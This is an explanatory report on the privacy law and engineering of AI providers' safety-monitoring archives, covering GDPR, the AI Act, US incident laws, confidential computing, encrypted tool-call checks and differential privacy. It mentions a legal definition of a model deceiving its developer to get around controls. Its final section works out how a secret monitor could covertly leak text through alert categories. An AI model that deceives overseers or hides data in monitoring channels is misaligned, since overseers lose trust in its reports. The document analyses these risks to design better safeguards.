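The provider can plausibly claim to be working for the clinic when it scans the clinic's traffic to warn it about a stolen key. But if it scans the same traffic to enforce its own usage policy or to protect strangers from an attack, it has chosen the purpose itself, and the GDPR treats it as a controller rather than a processor for that part of the work. The provider then needs its own legal basis for keeping the patient's email, and the clinic needs one for handing it over.

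A provider can be a controller even if its staff cannot read the data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, says in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that a company can be a joint controller, sharing responsibility with another, without any access to the data. Earlier EDPB guidance lists how long to keep data among the decisions that belong to a controller.

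The two systems that store records with the customer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, seem to give the provider different legal roles. OpenAI requires customers to keep the records for 30 days and receives the category and severity of each alert so that it can act against accounts. It therefore looks more like a joint controller than a processor. Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer and reportedly lets the customer choose the retention period, so it has a better claim to be a processor.

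### Testing a 30-day archive

Suppose the provider is a controller and keeps 30 days of the clinic's agent transcripts to detect misuse. At 200 requests a day, that is about 6,000 exchanges. The provider can't sensibly ask for consent, because an attacker would refuse it. It would normally rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis in Article 6 with a three-step test.

A provider can usually show that its interest in safety monitoring is legitimate. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models gives detecting fraudulent behaviour and improving threat detection as examples of legitimate interests. However, in a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice ruled that a commercial company cannot, in principle, treat helping the police to catch criminals as its own legitimate interest. The provider should therefore base its case on protecting its service, its customers and the people whom an attacker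 might harm.

The provider must show that the archive is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work just as well. Alternatives include monitoring live, keeping only a count of flags, keeping the archive for less time, or having the customer hold the records. If the provider offers customer-held storage to banks, it becomes harder to argue that it must hold a clinic's transcripts itself. It can reply that an unknown customer may be the attacker, but that argument is weak for a licensed clinic, even though it is a good one for an anonymous account.

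Providers must also justify how long they keep the archive. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA, a German credit agency that kept records of people's discharged debts for three years, although the public insolvency register deleted them after six months. AI providers have no comparable register, but they could measure how many attacks they catch with different amounts of history. Without such figures, a 30-day archive is most likely to fail at this step of the legal test.

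Whether the patients' interests outweigh the provider's depends partly on what people can reasonably expect. Someone with a ChatGPT account might expect some security checks, but a patient who emails her doctor probably doesn't expect an American company to keep a copy in its safety archive. Safeguards count in the provider's favour. If a monitor wrongly flags one exchange in 1,000, reviewers would open only about six of the 6,000, and encryption, an access log and automatic deletion would reduce the risk to the rest. With those safeguards and some evidence to justify the 30 days, a provider would probably pass the test for ordinary business correspondence.

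The United Kingdom has made this test easier. Its version of the GDPR now lists "recognised" legitimate interests, including detecting and preventing crime. A company that relies on one of them must still show that it needs the data, but it can skip the balancing step.

### Health data

Medical data need a further justification. Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing "special categories" of data, which include data about health, religion, sexual orientation and political opinions, unless one of its exceptions applies, and legitimate interests are not among those exceptions.

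The ban can cover a whole transcript. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban applies to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Nearly all the clinic's exchanges would contain a sensitive item.

The clinic can rely on an exception for health care, but that exception doesn't obviously extend to a provider looking for hackers. Patients could give explicit consent, though the clinic would have to ask each one. National law can also allow processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The UK has a provision of this kind for preventing or detecting unlawful acts, but the EU has no equivalent that applies in every member state.

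*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in July, amended the EU's AI Act to let companies use sensitive data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The regulation contains no comparable specific permission for detecting misuse. Its preamble lists "abuse detection mechanisms" among possible safeguards against sexual deepfakes and child abuse images, but providers that track misuse are still expected to comply fully with privacy law.

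A provider that knows its customer is a clinic would have a weak argument that the medical details reach its archive only by accident. The EDPB has considered a similar argument about companies that copy text from the web to train models. According to GRC Report's *EDPB Draws Sharper Lines Around Anonymous Data & AI Web Scraping*, the Board thinks an earlier ruling on search engines may help a company that collects sensitive data only incidentally. But the company must take steps to avoid collecting such data, and the ruling gives no general exemption.

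The provider is probably safest if it monitors the clinic's traffic only on the clinic's instructions, as its processor, or if it checks the traffic in real time and stores nothing.

### Erasure and impact assessments

Under Article 17, people can ask a company to erase their data, and the company normally has a month to respond. A transcript in a 30-day archive will usually expire before that deadline. The right matters much more for flagged conversations that Anthropic may keep for two years and the scores that it may keep for seven. A company can refuse if it has overriding reasons to keep the data or needs them for a legal claim, so an attacker could not use Article 17 to destroy evidence of an attack.

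The clinic's patient would have trouble using this right. She doesn't know the provider's name, and the provider may be unable to find her records without the clinic's help. The GDPR generally requires a controller to inform people when it gets their data from someone else, but makes an exception where informing them would take disproportionate effort.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it begins processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Large-scale use of health data is one of the law's examples. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains that the company cannot reduce, the company must consult the regulator before processing begins. The GDPR does not require companies to publish the assessment, so the public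 may never see it.

### Are activations personal data?

These rules apply only to personal data. If activations are anonymous, a provider could keep them as long as it likes. No court or data protection authority appears to have ruled yet on whether they are anonymous.

The EDPB's anonymisation guidelines set out two questions: whether the information relates to a person, and whether someone could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Distinguishing a person from others so that they can be treated differently counts as identifying them, even without a name. Activations stored under an individual subscriber's account number are therefore personal data, even if nobody can recover a word of the text. The clinic's account is a harder case because it belongs to an organisation, so the patient is identifiable only if someone can work out what she wrote from the activations.

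In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB considered the related question of whether a trained model is itself personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in 2024 that a language model's weights do not contain personal data, but the EDPB preferred to judge each model separately. For a model to be anonymous, the chance of extracting training data from it, whether directly or by asking it questions, must be insignificant. Weights mix traces of an enormous number of texts, most of which are hard to recover. Activations come from one particular text, and researchers have recovered such texts almost perfectly. If weights can fail the EDPB's test, activations for every token should fail it more easily.

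The most important ruling is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), from the Court of Justice. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank for comments. It replaced their names with random codes and sent 1,104 of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. Only the Board could link the codes to the names. The EU's data protection supervisor argued that the comments remained personal data for everyone, because the Board could still identify who wrote them.

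The Court disagreed. The comments were personal data for the Board, which could look up each author. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors by other means, such as checking the comments against other information. The same data can therefore be personal for one organization and anonymous for another.

Model weights play much the same role as the Board's key, because whoever has them can turn activations back into text. For a provider with its own model's weights, activations for every token are therefore very likely personal data. The position of others varies:

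| Who has the activations | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Personal data | It has the weights and can recover the text |
| A cloud company that stores them for the provider | Personal data | The EDPB judges a processor's data from the controller's point of view |
| An independent auditor without the weights | Depends on the case | The auditor might train a model to translate the activations, or pass them to someone with the weights |
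| Anyone who has them after the weights leak | Personal data | Anyone could then recover the text |

The last row follows from the EDPB's warning that anonymous data can become personal again as techniques improve or more information becomes available. A provider that shares activations with an auditor still has its own duties. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Board should have told people that it might pass on their comments, whether or not those comments were personal data for Deloitte.

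### The case that activations are anonymous

A provider could argue that it is not reasonably likely to recover the text, because the Court of Justice disregards methods that would take disproportionate time, money or labour. At $3 an hour for a graphics processor, the 46 hours needed to recover one clinic booking from Llama 3.1 8B would cost about $140. That is far too much to spend on every conversation, but not much to spend on reading one particular patient's email. Recovering text from larger models would cost more, although a provider with fast hardware and a better method might spend less.

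The EDPB gives little weight to the arguments that a provider has no reason to read the text and has forbidden its staff to try. It cautions against relying on a lack of motivation, because motives change and identification can happen by accident or under outside pressure. It also says that a contractual ban is not the same as a legal one, since the parties can revise or ignore it. An internal rule is weaker still, because the provider can change it without anyone else's agreement.

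A legal ban on recovering text from activations counts against classifying them as personal data, because the EDPB assumes that people generally obey the law. But the GDPR can't be that ban. It would restrict the recovery only if the activations were already personal data, so using it to show that they aren't would be circular.

The provider has a better argument that its data are anonymous if it keeps only one averaged activation for a long conversation, without an account number. No known method can recover the conversation from that activation, and the provider may be unable to connect it to anyone. Even so, the EDPB warns that identification is more likely to succeed with detailed data that have many dimensions, and one activation can contain 8,192 numbers. The provider must also consider what it could infer without recovering any text. If a probe showed that the author had a heart condition,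 and the clinic had only one such patient that day, the activation might be enough to single her out.

If all activations count as personal data, a provider might have to send more than 100 GB of unreadable numbers to a user who used the right of access to request a copy of everything it held. A regulator could avoid this by accepting the text itself as the useful copy, so this practical problem doesn't justify calling the activations anonymous.

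The case that stored activations for every token are personal data is much stronger than the case that they are not. That does not make keeping them illegal, but the provider must justify it in the same way as keeping transcripts. The provider may still get some credit in the balancing step, since people can't casually read a list of numbers.

The EDPB could still change its advice. It accepted comments on the draft until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

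### What the EU may change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The part on AI became law in July 2026, but the part that would amend the GDPR has not become law.

The Commission wanted to amend the GDPR so that information would not be personal for a company that cannot identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This would have helped an auditor that holds activations without the model's weights, because it would no longer have mattered that the auditor could pass the activations to someone with the weights. It would have made little difference to the provider, which has the weights.

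EU governments rejected this change. The Council, which represents them, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing identifying details with codes, as the Single Resolution Board did).

The Commission also proposed an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out. Another proposed clause would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Both might help a provider that keeps a safety archive, if monitoring counts as operating the system. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), accuses the governments of "creating massive loopholes for AI". On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org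 still described the GDPR changes as planned on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*. The existing rules apply until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text.

### The AI Act's logs

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known duty to keep AI records. The duty applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who can get a loan. An agent that only books appointments would probably not be high-risk, but it probably would be if the clinic used it to decide which emergency patients to see first, because the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use.

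The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. No company therefore has to keep logs under these rules yet. The amendments did not change the wording of the three provisions on logs, but they let the Commission limit some duties for regulated products already subject to equally protective rules.

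*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission). The logs must help people identify risks, check the system after its sale and monitor how it operates. Under *Article 19*, the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months (activeMind.legal). *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (European Commission). Both minimums apply unless data protection law requires otherwise.

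None of these articles mentions prompts, reasoning or transcripts. For an agent that handles triage, an event log might read:

- 09:14:02: task started, model version 5.2
- 09:14:05: searched mailbox, one result
- 09:14:09: searched calendar, six results
- 09:14:15: assigned priority "routine"
- 09:14:16: booked slot 31
- 09:14:17: monitor score 0.02, no alert

This log contains no name and none of the patient's words. An investigator could learn from it that the agent had treated her case as routine, but not that she had mentioned chest pain. A regulator could reasonably expect a triage system to record the symptom that led to each decision, because otherwise nobody could find out why it had made a mistake. The system could record the symptom in a few words without keeping the whole email.

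Article 12 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. They must record at least when someone used the system, which database it searched, which staff verified the result, and the input data that led to a match. Even in this sensitive area, the minimum does not cover everything the system captures, such as the faces of people who did not match.

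The technical standards that should explain how to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements are late, which is one reason lawmakers postponed the rules. Until the standards appear, a cautious company may keep full transcripts. It would have to justify keeping the extra data under the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves in force.

### Reporting serious incidents

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually supply a general-purpose model, and it is often their customer who turns it into a high-risk system. A different part of the AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to document serious incidents and report them to the Commission. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, developers keep incident documentation for at least five years. The code does not commit them to keeping ordinary conversations in case an incident is discovered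 later.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers only deaths or injuries that follow from stolen weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

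The report to the emergency office need only include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law sets no retention period for customers' conversations. The only records it requires developers to keep are the unredacted versions of safety documents they publish, which they must hold for five years.

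New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It too requires a report but does not require developers to archive everyone's chats. The short deadline still gives developers a practical reason to store transcripts, because they will want the relevant ones at hand.

Neither law would have forced Anthropic to search its old transcripts for the break-ins it found months later. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that keeps no records is less likely to discover one. Legislators could fix this by requiring developers to search their own test records, without using customers' data.

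### Child sexual abuse material

US federal law comes closest to requiring a company to store a user's content for safety reasons. An online service that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. The service must then preserve what it reported for a year, up from 90 days before Congress changed the law in 2024. The duty also covers other reasonably accessible files that may give context.

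This helps explain why OpenAI keeps suspected abuse images even for customers with zero data retention. But the same law expressly does not require a company to monitor its users or search for such material. The duty begins only when the company knows about a particular case, so it does not justify storing everyone else's conversations.

Taken together, the duties to keep or report records are fairly limited:

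| Law or code | What the company must do | What it does not have to keep |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Record events in high-risk systems and keep the logs for at least six months | Full transcripts, as a general rule |
| EU code of practice | Keep documentation of serious incidents for five years | Ordinary conversations |
| California SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Customers' conversations |
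| New York RAISE Act | Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | Customers' conversations |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Report known cases and preserve the material for a year | Anything unrelated to a report |

A court can add to these duties during a lawsuit, as it did when the New York Times sued OpenAI. This creates a conflict when the data comes from European users, because the GDPR lets companies store data to comply with a legal obligation only if the obligation comes from EU law or the law of a member state. An American statute or court order does not qualify, so the company needs another legal basis, usually legitimate interests.

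### Regulators on agents and chatbots

Regulators have begun to publish advice on agents, though little of it deals directly with safety archives. In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned that companies may define an agent's purpose too broadly so that it can take on open-ended tasks. It added that agents may process more personal data than a task needs and may infer sensitive facts that nobody intended to collect. All of these problems can carry over into a transcript. The office presented this as an early look at the technology, not formal guidance. In February, Spain's data protection authority published more detailed advice, which recommends limits on what an agent stores in memory and for how long.

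In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they monitor the chatbots for harm to children and how they use or share personal information from conversations. Storing more chats may make it easier for a company to explain its monitoring but harder to account for its handling of personal information.

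### Minimisation rules in US states

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about twenty states have passed one. California allows companies to collect, use and keep personal data only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate to their purpose. It also requires them to tell people how long they intend to keep each category of data, or how they decide.

Maryland's law is stricter. A company may collect only data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the consumer has requested. For sensitive data, including health data, collection must be strictly necessary. Consumers don't request a safety archive, so on that wording alone, keeping one might be illegal.

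But Maryland's privacy law, like those of most states, does not restrict a company's ability to detect and respond to security incidents, fraud or illegal activity. A company relying on this exemption must still limit itself to what is necessary and proportionate. The exemption makes a 30-day archive easier to defend in Maryland than in Dublin, where a provider would have to pass the full legitimate-interests test and find an exception for the health data. The clinic's own records would mostly be outside the Maryland law anyway, because federal medical privacy rules cover them.

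Some newer state laws require only totals. Starting in July 2027, California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. The report may not contain information that identifies a user. An operator can comply by counting referrals, without keeping the conversations.

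## Whether monitoring can run on data that nobody can read

If software could monitor conversations that no person could read, a provider would find it harder to justify keeping a readable archive under the GDPR. Engineers can run the monitor and hold the data inside hardware that its operator cannot inspect, or have the monitor compute on encrypted data. They can also release only statistics about large groups, or store very little data.

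### Confidential computing

Encryption usually protects data on a disk or a network. But while a model processes the clinic patient's email, the text is readable in the computer's memory, and whoever administers the computer could copy it. Confidential computing protects the text during processing with an isolated environment, a part of the machine whose memory the hardware seals off from everything else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and the AI developer, explains that even the operating system cannot read this memory. The hardware also disables the debugging tools that would let someone watch the program run.

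Isolation does not help if the isolated program itself sends the email to an engineer, so the clinic also needs to know which program is running. When the program starts, the hardware calculates its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The hardware then signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This signed statement is an attestation. For the clinic, the process could run as follows:

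1. The provider publishes the code of its service, including the monitor, with the code's fingerprint.
2. The hardware loads the code and signs the fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The clinic's software checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints. If they differ, it sends nothing.
4. If they match, the clinic's software encrypts the email so that only the isolated environment can decrypt it.
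5. The model and the monitor read the email inside the environment. The encrypted reply goes to the clinic, and only the monitor score goes to the provider.

The provider can protect its model in the same way. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which a key-release service provides the model's decryption key only after the attestation passes. A cloud company can then run the model on its own machines without being able to read the weights or the customers' prompts.

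Key release could also fix a weakness in Private Safety Processing, which relies on OpenAI's internal controls to stop an engineer from reading the same records as the monitor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe key services that decrypt data only for an isolated environment that has passed attestation. If the customer's key service worked like this, an engineer who changed the monitor to print out conversations would also change its fingerprint, and the service would not release the key.

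### OpenAI's Private Inference

OpenAI is now trying this with a small group of businesses. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on 25 November 2026 that they were testing Private Inference, which runs OpenAI's models inside attested hardware. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company is adding computing capacity for a wider release but has given no date. OpenAI describes the product as an alpha version and has not published a price.

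Private Inference protects the text while the model processes it, and Private Safety Processing searches the stored history. OpenAI sells the two together to businesses as Private Intelligence. The employee leading the work called the test a first step toward "private intelligence for everyone". People with personal accounts would probably gain the most from that, since they cannot negotiate for better terms.

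In his talk at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Tetali argued that a provider can keep its models safe without broad visibility into users' data. He said encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards without making human access routine. He called this an open area and invited others to help set its standards.

### The cost in speed

Confidential computing reduces throughput, the amount of text a machine can process per second. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a loss of 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a loss of 11.5–20.2% on the same chip under heavier load. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) reduced the loss to 1–3% on the newer B200, compared with 30–40% for standard software.

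The software matters because the main processor sends the AI chip its instructions through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In a simplified test, Asad and Grunseid sent about 181 instructions for every step of text generation, and encryption made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the instructions together, encryption made the step take only 4% longer.

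Both authors work at a company called Confidential.ai. They measured a single machine with eight chips, and did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection holds. A model spread over several machines would also need encrypted links between them, which could add to the overhead. Still, OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the agents, so a few per cent more is unlikely to decide whether a provider adopts confidential computing.

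### Whom the customer must still trust

The customer has to trust the chip maker. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that anyone who holds a chip's secret key, or can certify a new key, could sign an attestation for software that the chip isn't running.

The customer must also trust whoever has physical access to the machine. According to SecurityWeek, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's isolated environments. An attacker could use some of these keys to undermine Nvidia's protection as well. Intel (2025) replied that its protection is not meant to cover physical attacks of this kind. But the provider and its cloud host have physical access, and they are the companies the customer wants protection from. Still,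 deliberately tampering with a machine is a much bigger step than opening a log file out of curiosity.

Ordinary mistakes may be a greater danger. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes recent break-ins at two small providers of confidential computing. One had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the hardware worked, but an attacker used software flaws to run malicious code. A larger company would have more security staff, but also a more complicated system to protect.

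Even when everything works, outsiders can see when a customer sends requests and how large they are. If the clinic's traffic rises every time a particular patient visits, someone watching the network could learn something about that patient without decrypting anything.

### Calculating a score on encrypted data

In confidential computing, the chip still decrypts the data before the model reads it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it.

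A simplified example shows how a monitor can help score a customer's numbers without learning them. Suppose the score is three times one number plus twice another, and the customer's numbers are 4 and 5, so the correct score is 22. To hide the numbers, the customer adds 10 to the first and 20 to the second, and sends 14 and 25. The monitor calculates 3 × 14 + 2 × 25 = 92. The customer knows that the added amounts raised the score by 3 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 70, and subtracts this to get 22.

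In this example, the customer has to know the monitor's weights, 3 and 2, to remove the disguise. Real schemes use harder mathematics that lets the customer decrypt the score with its own key, without knowing the weights. These schemes handle addition and multiplication well, which is most of what a simple classifier needs. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the technique too immature for running a whole AI model.

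The model therefore still has to process readable text. Encrypted scoring hides the text from the company that runs the monitor, but not from the company that runs the model. It would add little if Anthropic did both jobs, but would be more useful if the clinic hired a separate security company to check its agent's actions and did not want that company to read its patients' emails.

### SealCall

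Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, built a system for this situation. SealCall, which they presented in October 2026, checks each tool call before an agent makes it. The work is split between three domains:

- The agent execution domain runs the agent and proposes a tool call.
- The user control domain contains a trusted program, the controller, which reads the task and the proposed call, holds the secret key and decides whether the call may go ahead.
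- The audit service domain calculates on encrypted data and has neither the key nor the power to approve a call.

Suppose the clinic's agent is about to email a patient. The controller converts the clinic's instructions, the proposed email and the relevant earlier steps into a list of numbers (256 in the version the researchers timed). It encrypts the list and sends it to the auditor, whose software compares it with 16 encrypted examples of unsafe calls and returns 16 encrypted similarity scores. The controller decrypts the scores and blocks the email if the highest one passes a threshold. If the agent changes the email after the check, the controller requires another check.

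The researchers tested how well SealCall identified unsafe calls among 1,252 proposed calls from public collections, 535 of them unsafe. They used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of blocked calls that were unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe calls that the system blocked. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect system scores 1.

SealCall's mean F1 was 0.840, and it wrongly blocked 11.2% of the safe calls. These figures imply it stopped about 446 of the 535 unsafe calls and about 80 of the 717 safe ones. If the clinic's agent handled 200 requests a day with three tool calls each, SealCall would block about 67 harmless calls daily at the same error rate. The test cases were probably harder than booking appointments, but a clinic could not tolerate even a third as many wrongly blocked calls.

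Encryption caused very few of these problems. In a separate test with 760 records, the system always made the same decision with encryption as without it. Encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds on average, about 9,000 times as long as the same calculation on readable numbers. Including text preparation but not network time, a check took 0.663 seconds. An agent that made 100 tool calls would finish about a minute later, which most customers could accept.

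The monitor is the weak part of the system. When Luo and colleagues replaced SealCall's comparison with an ordinary classifier, the F1 score rose to 0.913, and encrypted scoring took only 0.043 seconds. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms, a classifier that used only the tool's name scored 0.846, while the full system scored 0.812. The test cases seem to contain obvious clues that a real attack might lack.

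In another experiment, the researchers kept the proposed call the same and changed what the user had authorised. They built 80 scenarios of four decisions each, and SealCall did not get all four right in any scenario. For an agent that can send email, this is a serious failure, because a message that is fine to send to one recipient may breach confidentiality if sent to another.

SealCall also works only if the auditor follows the procedure. A dishonest auditor could approve a dangerous call by returning a false score. An honest auditor never learns the result, so it cannot warn other customers about an attack or act against a customer who is the attacker. SealCall is therefore much better suited to a customer that wants to supervise its own agent than to a provider that wants to catch criminals.

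### Releasing only statistics

A provider that only wants to know how people in general use or misuse its model can use a system like Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024). A model writes a short summary of each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model describes each group. Clio drops groups that are too small, and another automated check looks for private information in the descriptions. An analyst might learn that many people use Claude to schedule medical appointments, without seeing any of their conversations.

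Clio keeps conversations away from analysts, but the software still has to read them. Its protection also depends on models detecting every private detail, which nobody can guarantee.

Urania, which Google researchers presented in 2025, uses differential privacy to mathematically guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny additional probability, δ. Urania adds noise when it groups conversations and counts their keywords. A model then writes descriptions of the groups from the common keywords instead of the conversations.

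Suppose a system counts how many accounts asked about each topic. With ε = 1, it could add random noise that typically changes a count by about one. This hardly affects the count for a topic that 10,000 accounts raised, but a topic raised by only one can't be told apart from noise. The provider can therefore measure common uses reliably but would miss rare ones, which include most serious attacks.

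The same guarantee prevents the system from detecting a lone attacker reliably. Suppose it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of days without an attack. With ε = 1, one attacker can increase the chance of an alarm by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, so the system would raise an alarm on at most 0.27% of the days when that person attacked. Catching the attacker half the time with the same false alarm rate would take a 500-fold increase, which requires an ε of at least about 6.2. An ε that large would also weaken the protection for patients, because the guarantee covers everyone equally.

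Large campaigns are easier to detect. For a group of k people, the limit on the change in probability rises to e^(kε). With ten attackers and ε = 1, the limit is a factor of about 22,000, which is too loose to prevent detection. Anthropic reported in 2024 that Clio had helped it find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules.

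Anthropic had to identify those accounts to remove them. A differentially private summary could not have supplied a reliable list, because each name on it would reveal something about one account. A provider can learn from aggregate analysis that it needs a new monitor and what the monitor should look for, but it needs another system to decide whom to ban.

### Keeping less

A provider can also process the text in memory, delete it, and store only what later detection needs. A count of flags is the smallest such record, but the provider cannot use it to link requests that look harmless on their own.

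The provider could link some requests without storing the server names in them. Software could replace each name with a code calculated from the name and a secret key. The same name and key would produce the same code, so a monitor could detect that an account had asked about the same server on three different days. If the provider deleted the key each month and started using a new one, nobody could link the old codes to new ones. Until a key was deleted, anyone who had it could test a guess by calculating the code for a known name.

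Another option is to redact the text before storing it. OpenAI released its Privacy Filter in April 2026 with downloadable weights, so a clinic could run it on its own computers. In OpenAI's example, the filter replaces the recipient's name in a business email with a label, but leaves the subject line about planning for the next quarter. A filter like this protects names and telephone numbers much better than business secrets. If the provider runs the filter, the customer has to trust that nobody kept the original.

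### Opening records only after a flag

A provider that stores full text can make it difficult to open. Software could encrypt each conversation and split the key into two parts that work only together, one held by the safety team and the other by a second approver. When a monitor flagged a conversation, both would have to agree before anyone could read it.

The software could also require several flags before the safety team can get the key. For example, it could hide the key in a parabola and release one point on the curve with each flag. The team could work out the key only after the third flag, because three points determine a parabola but infinitely many parabolas pass through two. Apple proposed a similar threshold in 2021 for finding known child abuse images in people's photo libraries. It later dropped the plan, after critics warned that governments could demand searches for other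 material.

The main drawback of staged access is the staff time it requires. In the earlier example of 10 million accounts, the monitor raised about 100,000 false alarms a month. If a second approver spent two minutes on each, the work would take about 3,300 hours a month, enough to occupy about 20 people full time. Anyone who has to approve hundreds of requests a day is likely to stop reading them carefully. The three-flag rule would reduce the work to about 6,200 accounts, which one or two people could handle.

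The choice of second approver determines what the arrangement protects against. If both approvers work for the provider, they can stop a curious colleague, but the company or a court can still order them to open everything. If the customer holds the other part of the key and is also the attacker, they can refuse to use their part. An independent organisation avoids both problems, but it would have to respond quickly at any hour, and the customer would have to trust it too.

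### Detection over time needs a memory

Confidential computing can hide a monitor's history from people, but the history is still stored somewhere, so a court could seek it. A judge could order the provider to change its software to export the conversations. The provider could comply if it controls which software gets the key that decrypts the history. If the customer's key service releases the key only to software versions the customer has approved, the provider would need the customer's help to comply, and the court would have to turn to the customer.

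The same arrangement makes it harder to search old records for a newly discovered jailbreak. A new monitor has a different fingerprint, so each customer would have to approve it before it could process their records. This would give customers a veto over new uses of their data, but some would be slow to respond, and any who were attackers would not respond. Even routine updates would be delayed if a customer insisted on reviewing each one.

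### Appeals need evidence

An automated system could review some appeals without showing the conversation to a person. Gloria Z describes a design in which flagged data go to another private system, which makes the moderation decision. This might correct simple mistakes, such as mistaking a novelist's dialogue for a real threat. It works less well when the explanation is outside the conversation. For example, a security tester may need to show a contract, which somebody has to verify. The reviewing system may also repeat the original mistake if its model is similar to the monitor's.

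When a customer shares a conversation to support an appeal, as OpenAI allows under Private Safety Processing, the provider needs to know that the customer has not edited it. To make this possible, the isolated software could fingerprint every flagged exchange, mixing in a random number so that nobody could test guesses at the text. The provider would keep the 32-byte fingerprint, and the customer would keep the exchange and the random number. If the customer appealed, the provider could recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that the exchange had not changed.

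This works only if the customer has kept the records, because a fingerprint cannot bring back the text.

### Checking what a monitor reports

An attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. Someone still has to read the code and confirm that it produces the fingerprint in the attestation. *OpenPcc* (2026) notes that outsiders have trouble verifying Google's Private AI Compute because Google has published neither the source code nor a finished program to inspect.

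Reviewers can miss problems in published code. Miller writes that four volunteer reviews, including his own, missed a flaw in one service's encryption that could let an insider read the model's answers. Gloria Z adds that the fingerprint may leave out settings that change what the software does. A reviewer could then approve a program that behaves differently on the provider's machines.

A provider also has good reason not to publish its monitor, because attackers could practise against it. The provider could publish only the program that controls what leaves the isolated environment and keep the monitor's weights secret. Reviewers could then confirm that the provider receives only a category and a severity, but they could not tell from the code whether the monitor also labelled conversations with journalists as "cyber misuse".

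A secret monitor could even leak text through the alerts it is allowed to send. If each alert gave one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels, it could take 64 values and so carry 6 bits. A monitor designed to leak data could send an alert for each of the clinic's 200 daily requests, or 1,200 bits a day. That is enough for 150 characters, such as a patient's name and diagnosis. If the published program allowed at most five alerts a day, the monitor could send only about eight characters, including what it could encode by choosing which requests to flag. The customer should also receive every alert, as it does under Private Safety Processing, because it would probably notice if many of them were strange.

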